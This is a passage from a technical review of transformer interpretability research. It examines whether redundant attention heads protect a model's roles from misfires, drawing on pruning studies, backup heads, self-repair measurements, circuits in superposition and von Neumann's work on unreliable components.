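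Bushnaq and colleagues' results don't meet this criterion either. Previous-token behaviour is visible in head 1, and attention to distant boundaries is visible in head 4. The "it is" and "there is" detectors are mostly in head 3. The decomposition makes the important finding that one set of weights produces similar behaviour in several heads, but it didn't uncover a behaviour that was invisible in every individual head. The Lorsa unit for "you" doesn't meet the criterion either, because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads.

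Luger and colleagues would also be interested in a role hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. The boundary rule comes closer to this, because head 1 looks like a previous-token head and its attention to boundaries is a weaker, secondary behaviour. But it isn't a clear example, because the same rule is conspicuous in head 4.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. He and colleagues treat a unit that spreads over several heads as evidence of attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads, and they don't claim to have shown this. Layer 1 has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents for its six heads, but several subcomponents can belong to one computation, so these counts don't establish whether the layer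 performs more than six computations.

A confirmed case of attention superposition, as Luger and colleagues define it, would be of limited help in answering the redundancy question. If a role is visible only in the combined output of several heads, each head probably supplies something that the others don't. Duplicate heads would not meet the definition, because each would show the role by itself. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore not evidence against redundancy.

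### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers often describe how a model performs a task by finding a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and MLP layers that is enough to perform it. If several different circuits work equally well, some parts of the model may be able to replace others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

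In their main task, copying, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common across the conditions. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers drew three sets of prompts for each condition and extracted a circuit from each set, which gave 75 circuits.

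The extraction method, called ACDC, tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's signal with the signal from a prompt without the repetition, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared, on average, 39% of all the connections found in either one, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and circuits for rare words were usually larger. These differences might suggest that the model uses somewhat different mechanisms for rare and common words.

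Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added the connections that appeared in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition where those connections had been found, and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialization because the supposedly specialised connections helped almost equally in every condition.

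Circuits from the same band were interchangeable too. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on prompts drawn for another circuit was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts. The researchers attribute this to the model having several routes for the same computation, so small differences between prompts can change which dispensable connections ACDC keeps.

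To check that their methods could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers on a task with two different rules. As expected, the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function. A grammar task in the Pythia models gave the same main result as the copying task.

This is good evidence that some connections can replace others, but weaker evidence that whole heads can. The heads most important for copying seem to be common to all conditions. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head are in the shared core. The varying connections more often involve heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

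In the largest model, the connections shared by the interchangeable circuits gave an accuracy of only about 12% on their own. Keeping every outgoing connection from the heads and MLP layers in this shared set raised accuracy to about 97%. The shared set was therefore mostly missing connections from components it already contained, rather than additional heads. Interchangeable circuits can differ mainly in which connections they use between the same heads.

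The copying task also had no complete backup outside the circuits, and the alternative circuits depended on a common core. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the model in place, accuracy fell to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others.

A circuit that works alone may not work when the rest of the model is active. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost". With only those six active, the probability of "her" was 0.90, higher than the full model's 0.59. But when an optimiser could restore whichever other subcomponents did the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six could promote "her" but couldn't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. A more robust explanation needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the optimiser could lower the probability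 to 0.44. Spare heads that can take over a role in isolation might likewise be too weak to overcome the wrong output of a faulty head.

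## How redundancy could protect a role from misfires

Redundancy could protect a role because the outputs of heads add up in the residual stream. If several heads write the same thing, a misfire in one of them removes only part of the total. But a model has a fixed number of heads, so if each role uses more of them, each head has to take on more roles, and every extra role is another opportunity to misfire. Redundancy can therefore help or hurt, depending mainly on how often roles collide and whether the heads that share a role misfire at the same time.

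### How several heads dilute a misfire

In the earlier example of a pronoun inside brackets, competition from the bracket cut a head's attention to "Mary" from 0.75 to 0.25. If no other head supplies the name, the model loses 67% of the signal. If three heads copy the name with equal strength and only one of them also tracks brackets, their combined weight on "Mary" falls from 2.25 to 1.75, a loss of 22%.

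Whether the prediction survives depends on the margin. Suppose the heads that share the role normally add $T$ points to the right token's logit, and the rest of the model gives a wrong token a lead of $b$. If a fraction $f$ of the heads misfire, the right token loses $fT$. The misfiring heads may also promote the wrong token. If they would add $U$ points to it when all of them misfired, the right token still wins as long as

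$$(1-f)\,T > b + f\,U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{T-b}{T+U}$$

With $T = 6$ and $b = 3$, the model still predicts the right token when just under half of the heads write nothing ($U = 0$). If each failing head instead adds as much to the wrong token as it should have added to the right one ($U = 6$), the limit falls to just under a quarter of the heads. One such misfire among three heads therefore changes the prediction, but one among five leaves the right token ahead, 4.8 to 4.2.

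Wrong outputs do less damage when they differ. If two of the five heads misfire, the right token keeps 3.6 points. It still wins if the misfires promote two unrelated tokens, because the leading wrong token stays at 3. If both misfires promote the leading wrong token, that token rises to 5.4 and wins. In general, the combined size of equally large errors grows with the square root of their number when their directions are unrelated, and in proportion to their number when they share a direction. Nine errors together are therefore about three times as large as one if they are unrelated, and nine times as large if they are identical.

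### Why more cover means more collisions

The drawback of redundancy is that each head has more roles. As a made-up example, suppose a layer has $H = 12$ heads and $M = 24$ roles, with $r$ heads for each role. If the roles are spread evenly, each head has $Mr/H$ roles, which is two when $r = 1$ and six when $r = 3$.

Suppose the context requires one particular role, and each of the other roles is active with probability $q$, independently of the rest. To keep things simple, assume that a head fails completely whenever at least one of its other roles is active. The probability that a given head fails is then

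$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{Mr/H - 1}$$

With three heads, the role fails with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$ if at least two must work, and with probability $p^3$ if one is enough. The table gives the chance that the role fails:

| $q$ | One head | Three heads, two needed | Three heads, one needed | Five heads, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.18% | 0.002% | 0.08% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.04% | 1.7% |
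| 5% | 5% | 13% | 1.2% | 27% |

When $q$ is 0.5%, three heads reduce the failure rate by almost two thirds, even though each head misfires five times as often as a single head would. When $q$ is 5%, each of the three heads misfires 23% of the time, and the role fails more often than it would with one head. The break-even point is close to 1.5%. However, if each head contributes so much that one surviving head is enough, three heads help even when $q$ is 5%, despite the frequent collisions.

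Even when redundancy reduces the number of failures, it raises the average loss of output. At $q = 0.5\%$, a role with one head loses 0.5% of its output on average, while a role with three heads loses 2.5%, usually from one head at a time. Redundancy therefore replaces rare complete losses with more frequent partial ones, which helps only if later layers tolerate partial losses. It would not help in the regression models, because their output had to match a particular number.

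### Heads that misfire together

The calculation assumes that different heads misfire for different reasons. If three heads instead share both role A and role B, all three misfire whenever both roles are active. In the bracket example, their combined weight on "Mary" would fall from 2.25 to 0.75, the same 67% loss as with one head. Role A then fails with probability $q$, so the two extra heads don't protect it.

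In a full layer, redundancy can make roles fail more often. If the 12 heads form four groups of three, and every head in a group has the same six roles, then each role fails whenever any of the other five is active. At $q = 0.5\%$, this happens 2.5% of the time, five times as often as with one head per role.

Heads that share a role therefore need to differ in their other roles, which is possible only for a limited number of roles. Twelve heads form 66 pairs, and a role with three heads uses three of them, so the layer has room for at most 22 roles if no two heads share more than one. The example has 24, so some roles must have two heads in common. A role that shares two of its three heads with one other role fails about 0.64% of the time at $q = 0.5\%$, slightly more often than a role with one head. The 0.18% in the table is a best case that not all 24 roles can reach.

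Different partner roles can also become active together. One head might track brackets, a second quotation marks and a third footnote numbers, and a sentence in an academic text could contain all three. A shared input has the same effect, as with the previous-token heads in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, which rely on one query subcomponent.

Whether redundancy helps also depends on the type of misfire. It can help with capture, where a partner role takes a head's attention away from the role that the context requires. But it can strengthen a false trigger, because several heads may perform the faulty role. In the example of the sad face, earlier layers mark the words after ":(" as inside brackets. If three heads track brackets, all three receive this wrong information and write "bracket still open", which makes the error three times as strong. With leakage, where part of a head's output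 falls along another role's direction, the result depends on whether the heads leak in the same direction or in different ones.

### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine could compute reliably if its parts sometimes failed. His basic part was a "majority organ", which has three inputs and copies whatever at least two of them agree on. If each input is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability $\varepsilon$, the output is wrong with probability

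$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the organ is perfect, this becomes $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$, the formula for three heads of which two must work. Because the organ can also fail, repeated voting keeps errors under control only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. If parts fail 8% of the time, the long-run error rate is about 10%.

That calculation describes the most favourable case. To make any network reliable, von Neumann's first construction needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with each further step, so a computation with 160 steps would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ parts.

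His second method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same message. A bundle counts as "yes" if more than 93% of its wires are active and as "no" if fewer than 7% are. Each computing step adds errors, so a "restoring organ" follows it and brings the bundle closer to all active or all inactive. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires still malfunctions in about 3% of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in only two or three in ten billion. Warren McCulloch, who helped found neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings, which required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

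The residual stream adds the heads' outputs together rather than taking a majority vote among them. But a later layer could act as a restoring organ if it responded fully to any input above a certain threshold. It would then treat two heads' worth of signal much like three. Without such a threshold, partial losses would pass from one layer to the next. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea, with "error correction" layers that let deep networks carry out more computations than their width would otherwise permit.

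Multiplexing also depends on randomness. Wires that come from the same source fail together, so von Neumann shuffled the wires between votes. He warned that errors could otherwise grow instead of cancelling out. He also assumed that a part fails at a constant rate whatever its inputs are, which he considered unrealistic.

For attention heads, this second assumption is wrong. A head that misfires on a text will misfire again if the model processes the same text in the same way. The probability $q$ in the earlier calculation is therefore the frequency of contexts that make a head misfire, not the rate of random faults inside it.

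This difference also affects what training is likely to produce. Judd and Munro (1992), in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, trained networks whose internal units misfired at random. The networks learned representations of different inputs that were harder to confuse, and these representations moved further apart as misfires became more frequent. This also protected the networks against the permanent loss of units. Training can therefore create protective redundancy when it can't prevent the faults. But a head's misfires follow from its weights, so training could also prevent them, for example by raising the attention score of the more important role.

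### Circuits in superposition

The closest published counterpart to the protection argument is about neurons. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) describes how a large network could contain many small, unrelated networks that together have more neurons than it does. Each neuron in the large network must then serve several small ones. If two small networks that share a neuron are active at once, that neuron receives conflicting inputs and misfires.

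The solution is to represent each neuron of a small network by many neurons in the large one and average their values. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, acknowledges that every large neuron then has to serve even more small networks, but considers the cost worth paying. Suppose $S$ large neurons represent one small neuron, $k$ small networks are active, and each of them uses a given large neuron with probability $p$. The chance that a fraction $c$ or more of the $S$ copies misfire is then less than about

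$$\left(\frac{e\,k\,p}{c}\right)^{cS}, \qquad p = \frac{mS}{M}$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are the numbers of neurons per layer in a small network and in the large one. Adding copies increases $p$, which makes collisions more likely, but it also increases the exponent, which makes it less likely that many copies misfire at once. For example, when $M = 100{,}000$, $m = 10$, $k = 5$ and $c = 0.2$, the bound on the failure rate is 0.5% with 10 copies, 0.03% with 20 and 0.003% with 40. With 100 copies it rises to 0.04%, so adding copies helps only up to a point, as in the calculation for heads.

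Some of the original mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected this by arranging the neurons so that two small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. An active small neuron from another circuit can then distort at most one of the $S$ copies, which makes up $1/S$ of the average. The arrangement also changes at every layer, so the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

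But the typical error doesn't depend on $S$. With more copies, two circuits are more likely to overlap, but each overlap does less damage. These two effects cancel in the mean squared error. Redundancy in this construction therefore protects against the worst cases, where several active circuits happen to interfere with the same one.

The construction controls ordinary errors in another way, by having its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. A small disturbance therefore doesn't activate a neuron that belongs only to inactive circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that errors would soon overwhelm the signal without some form of noise suppression. This supports the idea that spare units need a threshold to be useful.

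*Rotations in Superposition* describes such a network, which the researchers then built by hand. It had 1,000 neurons per layer, and each small circuit used four neurons per layer to rotate a two-dimensional vector. Without sharing neurons, 250 circuits would have fit. The theoretical limit grows with the square of the network's width and would be 62,500 if constant factors didn't matter. In practice, it was hard to fit even about 500 circuits without errors ruining the computation in the first few layers. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers explained that inactive circuits switch on by mistake once the errors become large enough. More copies would have helped, but the researchers' method of assigning neurons would then have made some circuits share more than one neuron.

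The hand-built network shows that the approach can work, but that its useful range may be narrow in a network of realistic size. The researchers suspect that real language models contain fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. For example, facts whose answer is "Paris" could share one general circuit. If the same is true of heads, collisions may be less common than a count of narrow roles would suggest, because two roles that need the same output don't interfere much.

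### Which assumptions carry over to heads

*Circuits in Superposition 2* assumes that only a few circuits are active at any time. Some head roles meet this condition, such as joining the two parts of a split year, but the attention rule for recent tokens in Bushnaq and colleagues' model applies at almost every position. A rarer role in the same head would almost always compete with that rule for attention, although it could still receive most of the attention if its score were high enough.

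The construction also assumes that inactive circuits output zero and are unaffected by small disturbances. Heads in their resting state behave similarly, since they attend to a token with a small value vector and so write very little. But softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, and a strong false match can make a head leave its resting state.

A third assumption is that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. This is doubtful for heads that share a role, because they must all recognise the same context and so probably have some features in common. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that circuits with similar functions can reuse each other's parts, but that their errors may then add up systematically.

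A layer may also have thousands of neurons but only a dozen or a few dozen heads, so statistical arguments that rely on large numbers of copies are weaker for heads. A role can extend over several layers, which makes more heads available, but some of them act too late to help the layers in between.

Second, roles sharing a head interfere with each other differently from circuits sharing a neuron. A neuron adds up its inputs, while a head has to divide a fixed amount of attention. However, a head can write each role's output in its own direction. This avoids much of the interference in the neuron construction, where the main source of error is active circuits disturbing inactive ones. Linsefors and Bushnaq say softmax might help reduce noise, but they haven't investigated it.

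### When extra heads add noise

A spare head can do harm when the context doesn't need it, contrary to what we have assumed so far. This happens in a model that Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. Each sequence contains one token with a signal, and the other tokens are pure noise. The model must reproduce the signal token by averaging the outputs of several heads. The direction of the signal varies between sequences and can be reversed.

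A head that gives a signal a high score gives the reversed signal a low one. When the reversed signal occurs, the head still has to attend to something, so it copies noise. Sagitova and colleagues prove that, with standard softmax, some error remains however strong the signal is. A fixed weight for each head doesn't solve the problem, because the same head is useful for some sequences and harmful for others.

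They then examine two alternatives to standard softmax. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one and an unsuitable head can contribute almost nothing. Bayes-softmax computes the weights of all the heads together, so heads with high scores count for more.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads. Head 1 gives the signal token a score of 6 and head 2 gives it −6, while both give every noise token a score of 0. For softmax-1, the constant is $e^3$, and the result is multiplied by 2 to make up for the inactive head. The combined weights are:

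| Method | Signal token | Each noise token |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Softmax-1 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.98 | 0.005 |

The constant in softmax-1 works like an additional token with a fixed score and a value vector of zero. The resting state has nearly the same effect in language models, so they may avoid much of this noise even though they use standard softmax. But the resting state reduces a head's output only when there is no good match, so it doesn't prevent a misfire in which another role matches strongly.

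Bayes-softmax could even make such a misfire worse. Suppose there are again five tokens. Two heads give the right token a score of 4, a third gives a wrong token a score of 6, and all other scores are 0. With a separate softmax for each head, the right token gets about 62% of the total attention and the wrong one 34%. With Bayes-softmax, the right token gets 21% and the wrong one 77%. Separate softmaxes limit each head to an equal share of the total, so one head with high scores can't outweigh the other two.

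Sagitova and colleagues also removed heads from trained eight-head models, increasing the remaining output to compensate. They could usually remove all but about one head per signal direction without much loss. When they removed more, models with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax deteriorated more than the standard ones. Being able to switch heads off therefore made the models more specialised and more dependent on the heads they needed.

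These results come from a single attention layer that has no output matrices or residual stream and whose queries don't depend on the text. The alternatives again outperformed standard softmax in a test with images of handwritten digits hidden among noise. But the harm from spare heads depends on the task. Sagitova and colleagues point out that in models of in-context regression, redundant heads become harmless in the limit.

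### What the argument predicts

If redundancy protects roles from misfires, heads that share a role should have three properties:

1. **Their other roles are rarely active when the shared role is needed.** In the 12-head example, three heads per role stop helping once each other role is active more than about 1.5% of the time, unless one surviving head is enough. The relevant measurement is how often two roles of the same head are active at the same position, because a role can be common without coinciding with the others.

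2. **They have different partner roles.** Two heads that share an induction role, for instance, should differ in what else they do, and their other roles should tend to be active in different contexts. Heads that have all their roles in common would be poor protection against capture, however many of them there are.

3. **They write similar outputs for the shared role.** Each head's contribution must also be large enough for the rest to succeed when one misfires. Bushnaq and colleagues' overlap scores combine all of a head's roles, so a proper test would compare the heads' outputs only in contexts where the shared role is active.

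## What removing heads shows about redundancy

Much of the evidence on whether heads can substitute for one another comes from experiments that remove them. After a head is removed, a model can still make the right prediction for two reasons. Other heads may already have been writing enough of the same output (standing redundancy), or later parts of the model may change their output once the head is gone (compensation).

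The claim that redundancy protects a head's roles depends on standing redundancy, meaning that the other heads' normal output is enough to outweigh a misfire. Compensation, in which other heads change their output after one is removed, would help only if a misfire triggered it too. Few experiments try to distinguish the two, so it takes some interpretation to tell which one a result shows.

### Pruning heads after training

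In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) asked how many heads two trained models needed. One was an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT, an early Google language model, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a head by multiplying its output by zero.

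The translation model has 96 heads that process the source sentence. When Michel and colleagues removed them one at a time, only eight removals significantly changed the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and four of those removals improved it. They then kept just one head in a layer and left the other layers intact. With the head chosen on separate data, this made no significant difference in half of the translation model's attention layers and in all of BERT's. The main exception was the last layer that carries information from the source sentence to the translation, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.6 points from a baseline of 36.

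They also pruned heads across the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when more were removed.

So most heads could be removed individually, but not all together. Standing redundancy would produce this pattern. In the earlier example of three heads that each add 2 points against a lead of 3, the model can lose any one head but not two. However, pruning heads in order from least to most important would produce a sharp drop even without redundancy, once it reached the heads that contribute most to performance. A better test would compare the damage from removing two heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If the heads are redundant, the joint damage should be larger.

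Removing a head can also have little effect on the model's average score because the head is usually inactive. If its role comes up in one sentence out of 200, the model could fail on all of those sentences while its average score barely changed. Average scores can therefore fail to reveal the loss of a role that other heads do little to back up, such as two of the roles of head 1.4.

Changes during training also suggest that some of these heads are unused rather than backups. Early in the training of a smaller translation model, removing heads lowered the score in proportion to the number removed, so most heads were about equally important. After ten passes through the training data, up to 40% of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85–90% of its score. Training seems to have concentrated the work in fewer heads, which would be unexpected if it were creating backups for each role.

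### Backup heads for completing a name

Pruning results don't show which role a removed head had, or what replaced it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) could examine both in GPT-2 Small because they had traced how the model chooses "Mary" over "John" in a name-completion task.

Two types of head share the role of detecting that "John" has occurred twice, each by a different route. Other heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".

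When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads compensated by copying "Mary" in their place. These heads were called backup name movers because they don't normally copy the name in this task. If the backup heads had already been copying "Mary" at full strength, they would have been ordinary name movers, and the role would have had standing redundancy.

### How to measure self-repair

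In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure compensation in a way that works for any head. Because the model's last step is close to linear, the correct token's logit is roughly a sum of contributions, one from each component. A head's direct effect is its contribution to this sum.

To remove a head, Rushing and Nanda replace its output with the output it produced on an unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. If nothing else in the model responds, the logit changes by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. Any difference between the two is self-repair:

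$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components compensate for the other 0.3, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This measure leaves out standing redundancy, and the following made-up cases show why. In each, the strongest wrong token has 3 points, so the right token needs more than 3 to win.

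| Arrangement | Right token before removal | Right token after removal | Self-repair | Right token still wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads add 2 each, and one is lost | 6 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| One head adds 4, and a later head adds 3.5 only if the first is missing | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| One head adds 6, and a later component subtracts 2 in response | 4 | 0 | 2 | No |

In the first case, the other two heads protect the prediction without changing, so self-repair is zero. In the last case, self-repair is positive because the later component stops subtracting, although nothing replaces the lost head. Heads can therefore be redundant even when self-repair is low, and high self-repair doesn't show that another head has taken over the role.

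### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

After McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer, while the remaining attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

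The attention response is more relevant to redundancy than the MLP response. An attention layer that increases its contribution may be doing the lost layer's work, like the later head in the second row of the table. An MLP layer that suppresses less is an example of the third row. The balance between the two responses shifted with depth. Compensation was most predictable after layer 23 of 32 was removed, and in that case it came almost entirely from the MLP layers.

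The experiment also can't reveal duplicate heads within a layer, because removing the whole layer removes all of them at once.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. GPT-2 was trained with dropout but Chinchilla was not, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use. They suggest that training might occasionally break a component and so favour models that still work when this happens, but they stress that this is conjecture. Misfires are another possible reason, since they can also leave an output too weak, but the experiment doesn't test this.

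### Repair of single heads in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens, but it rarely made up the full loss.

How much the later components compensated for a removed head also varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. Any protection from this process would therefore be very uneven.

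Part of the repair has nothing to do with other heads. Before it computes the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The divisor then falls to $S'$, and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component responds, the right token's logit changes by

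$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Even a small change in scale can offset much of the effect of removing a head. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the head's contribution.

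But LayerNorm scales up the other tokens' logits too. If the strongest wrong token had a logit of 14, none of it from the head, the right token led by 1 before the head was removed. Removing the head cuts that lead to 0.5, and the rescaling raises it to only 0.51. The rescaling therefore restores more than half of the right token's lost logit but only about 2% of its lost lead. Apart from the effect of constant terms, multiplying every logit by the same positive number can't change which token ranks first, so this kind of repair is of little use against a misfire.

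Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They calculated this figure as a share of the direct effect, limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, though they sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. They advise treating it as a rough sign that the mechanism matters.

They trace another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output, a process called erasure. If a head adds 1 point and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3, because the neuron then has nothing to cancel. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron in the last MLP layer made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.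 But which neurons mattered most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

### Why later heads take over

Backup heads come closer to real redundancy, because they perform the missing role. Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same task. The earliest one does it and writes a signal that the task is done, so the later ones stay inactive. If the first head is missing, a later head does the task.

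Some evidence supports this. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small also copy names in ordinary text, so they are active even when no other head has been removed. They also start copying names in the test sentences when they receive the residual stream that the main name movers read. Rushing and Nanda found heads in several models that contribute less when they receive a copy of their own output, which would be expected if that output included a signal that the task was complete.

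Rushing and Nanda report, as an informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. They suggest that models may have dedicated heads for such basic tasks. Those roles could still be redundant if several heads already perform them, since the remaining heads wouldn't need to change when one is lost.

### The copy-suppression head

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small shows how a component can produce self-repair without replacing what was removed. It lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

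McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this rule explains. They removed everything from the head except its ability to suppress a token it attends to, and allowed this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This reduced version kept 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions across a large sample of web text. The head therefore seems to have one main role, although its remaining behaviour could include others.

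In the name-completion task, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, attend to "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. These two heads lower the logit for "Mary", but not by enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers, the two heads had less to suppress, so they lowered the logit less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later components.

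The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers already predict, and they raise the logit of the names they attend to. After the removal, they attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit further. Both kinds of head push the logit of "Mary" back up, but only the backup heads copy the name.

The two suppression heads also appear to compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, which leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. If head 10.7 is removed, the prediction stays strong and head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error passes through head 11.10.

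This kind of compensation might also work against some misfires. If head 10.7 attended to the wrong word, the unwanted prediction of the repeated word would remain, and head 11.10 could suppress it without having to detect that head 10.7 had failed. But head 11.10 can do this because it is in the next layer. Duplicate heads in the same layer work at the same time, so they can't compensate for each other in this way.

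### Similar heads and the damage from removing them

If standing redundancy is common, removing a head that has a close counterpart should do less damage. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing this. They trained small GPT-style models from different random starting weights, up to 50 times for each design. For each head, they compared attention patterns to find the best match in the same layer of the other runs. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average match in one eight-layer model was almost 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth.

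Within a single model, heads in the same layer had the most similar attention patterns near the beginning and end of the model, and the most distinct patterns in the middle. Middle layers therefore seem to have the fewest obvious duplicates. But heads with similar attention patterns in other layers may still write different information.

Bali and colleagues then removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, removing a head without a good match in other training runs tended to do more damage than removing other heads in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from the 8 to 16 heads in a layer.

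This result is only indirectly about redundancy, because a head that appears in every training run may still have no duplicate in its own model. It would be more relevant to compare a head's similarity to the others in its layer with the damage from removing it. Bali and colleagues measured both but don't report how they are related.

They also found that the residual stream was considerably more similar between training runs than the heads were. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it fits the pattern in the toy models, where training determined the heads' combined output more consistently than what each head contributed to it.

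### Why one head may matter less in a larger model

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared the effect of removing heads in Pythia models of different sizes. They studied how the models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For pairs of sentences containing the same ambiguous word, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word and how well this distance predicted people's judgements of how related the two uses are.

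Researchers looked for heads that attended from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They then set these heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on the tokens' content. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the 14-million-parameter model, the distances explained about 15% of the variation in people's judgements. Disabling the chosen heads reduced this by 3 percentage points more than disabling the comparison heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, the distances explained 52%, and the extra loss averaged 0.1 percentage points across layers. The layer that matched people's judgements best showed no detectable extra loss.

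Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads in the larger model may overlap in function. That model has 16 times as many heads, so there is more room for overlap. However, removing one head would also do little damage if many heads each supplied a small part of the output, even if none were redundant. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to remove the heads in growing groups and see whether performance stays the same after the first few removals or drops slightly with each one.

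The choice of heads may also have exaggerated the difference. In the larger model, Rivière and Trott selected heads that attended to the relevant word across several types of sentence, and they note that these may not matter most in the sentences they tested. They compared only two models, so it isn't clear that the effect of removing a head shrinks steadily with model size.

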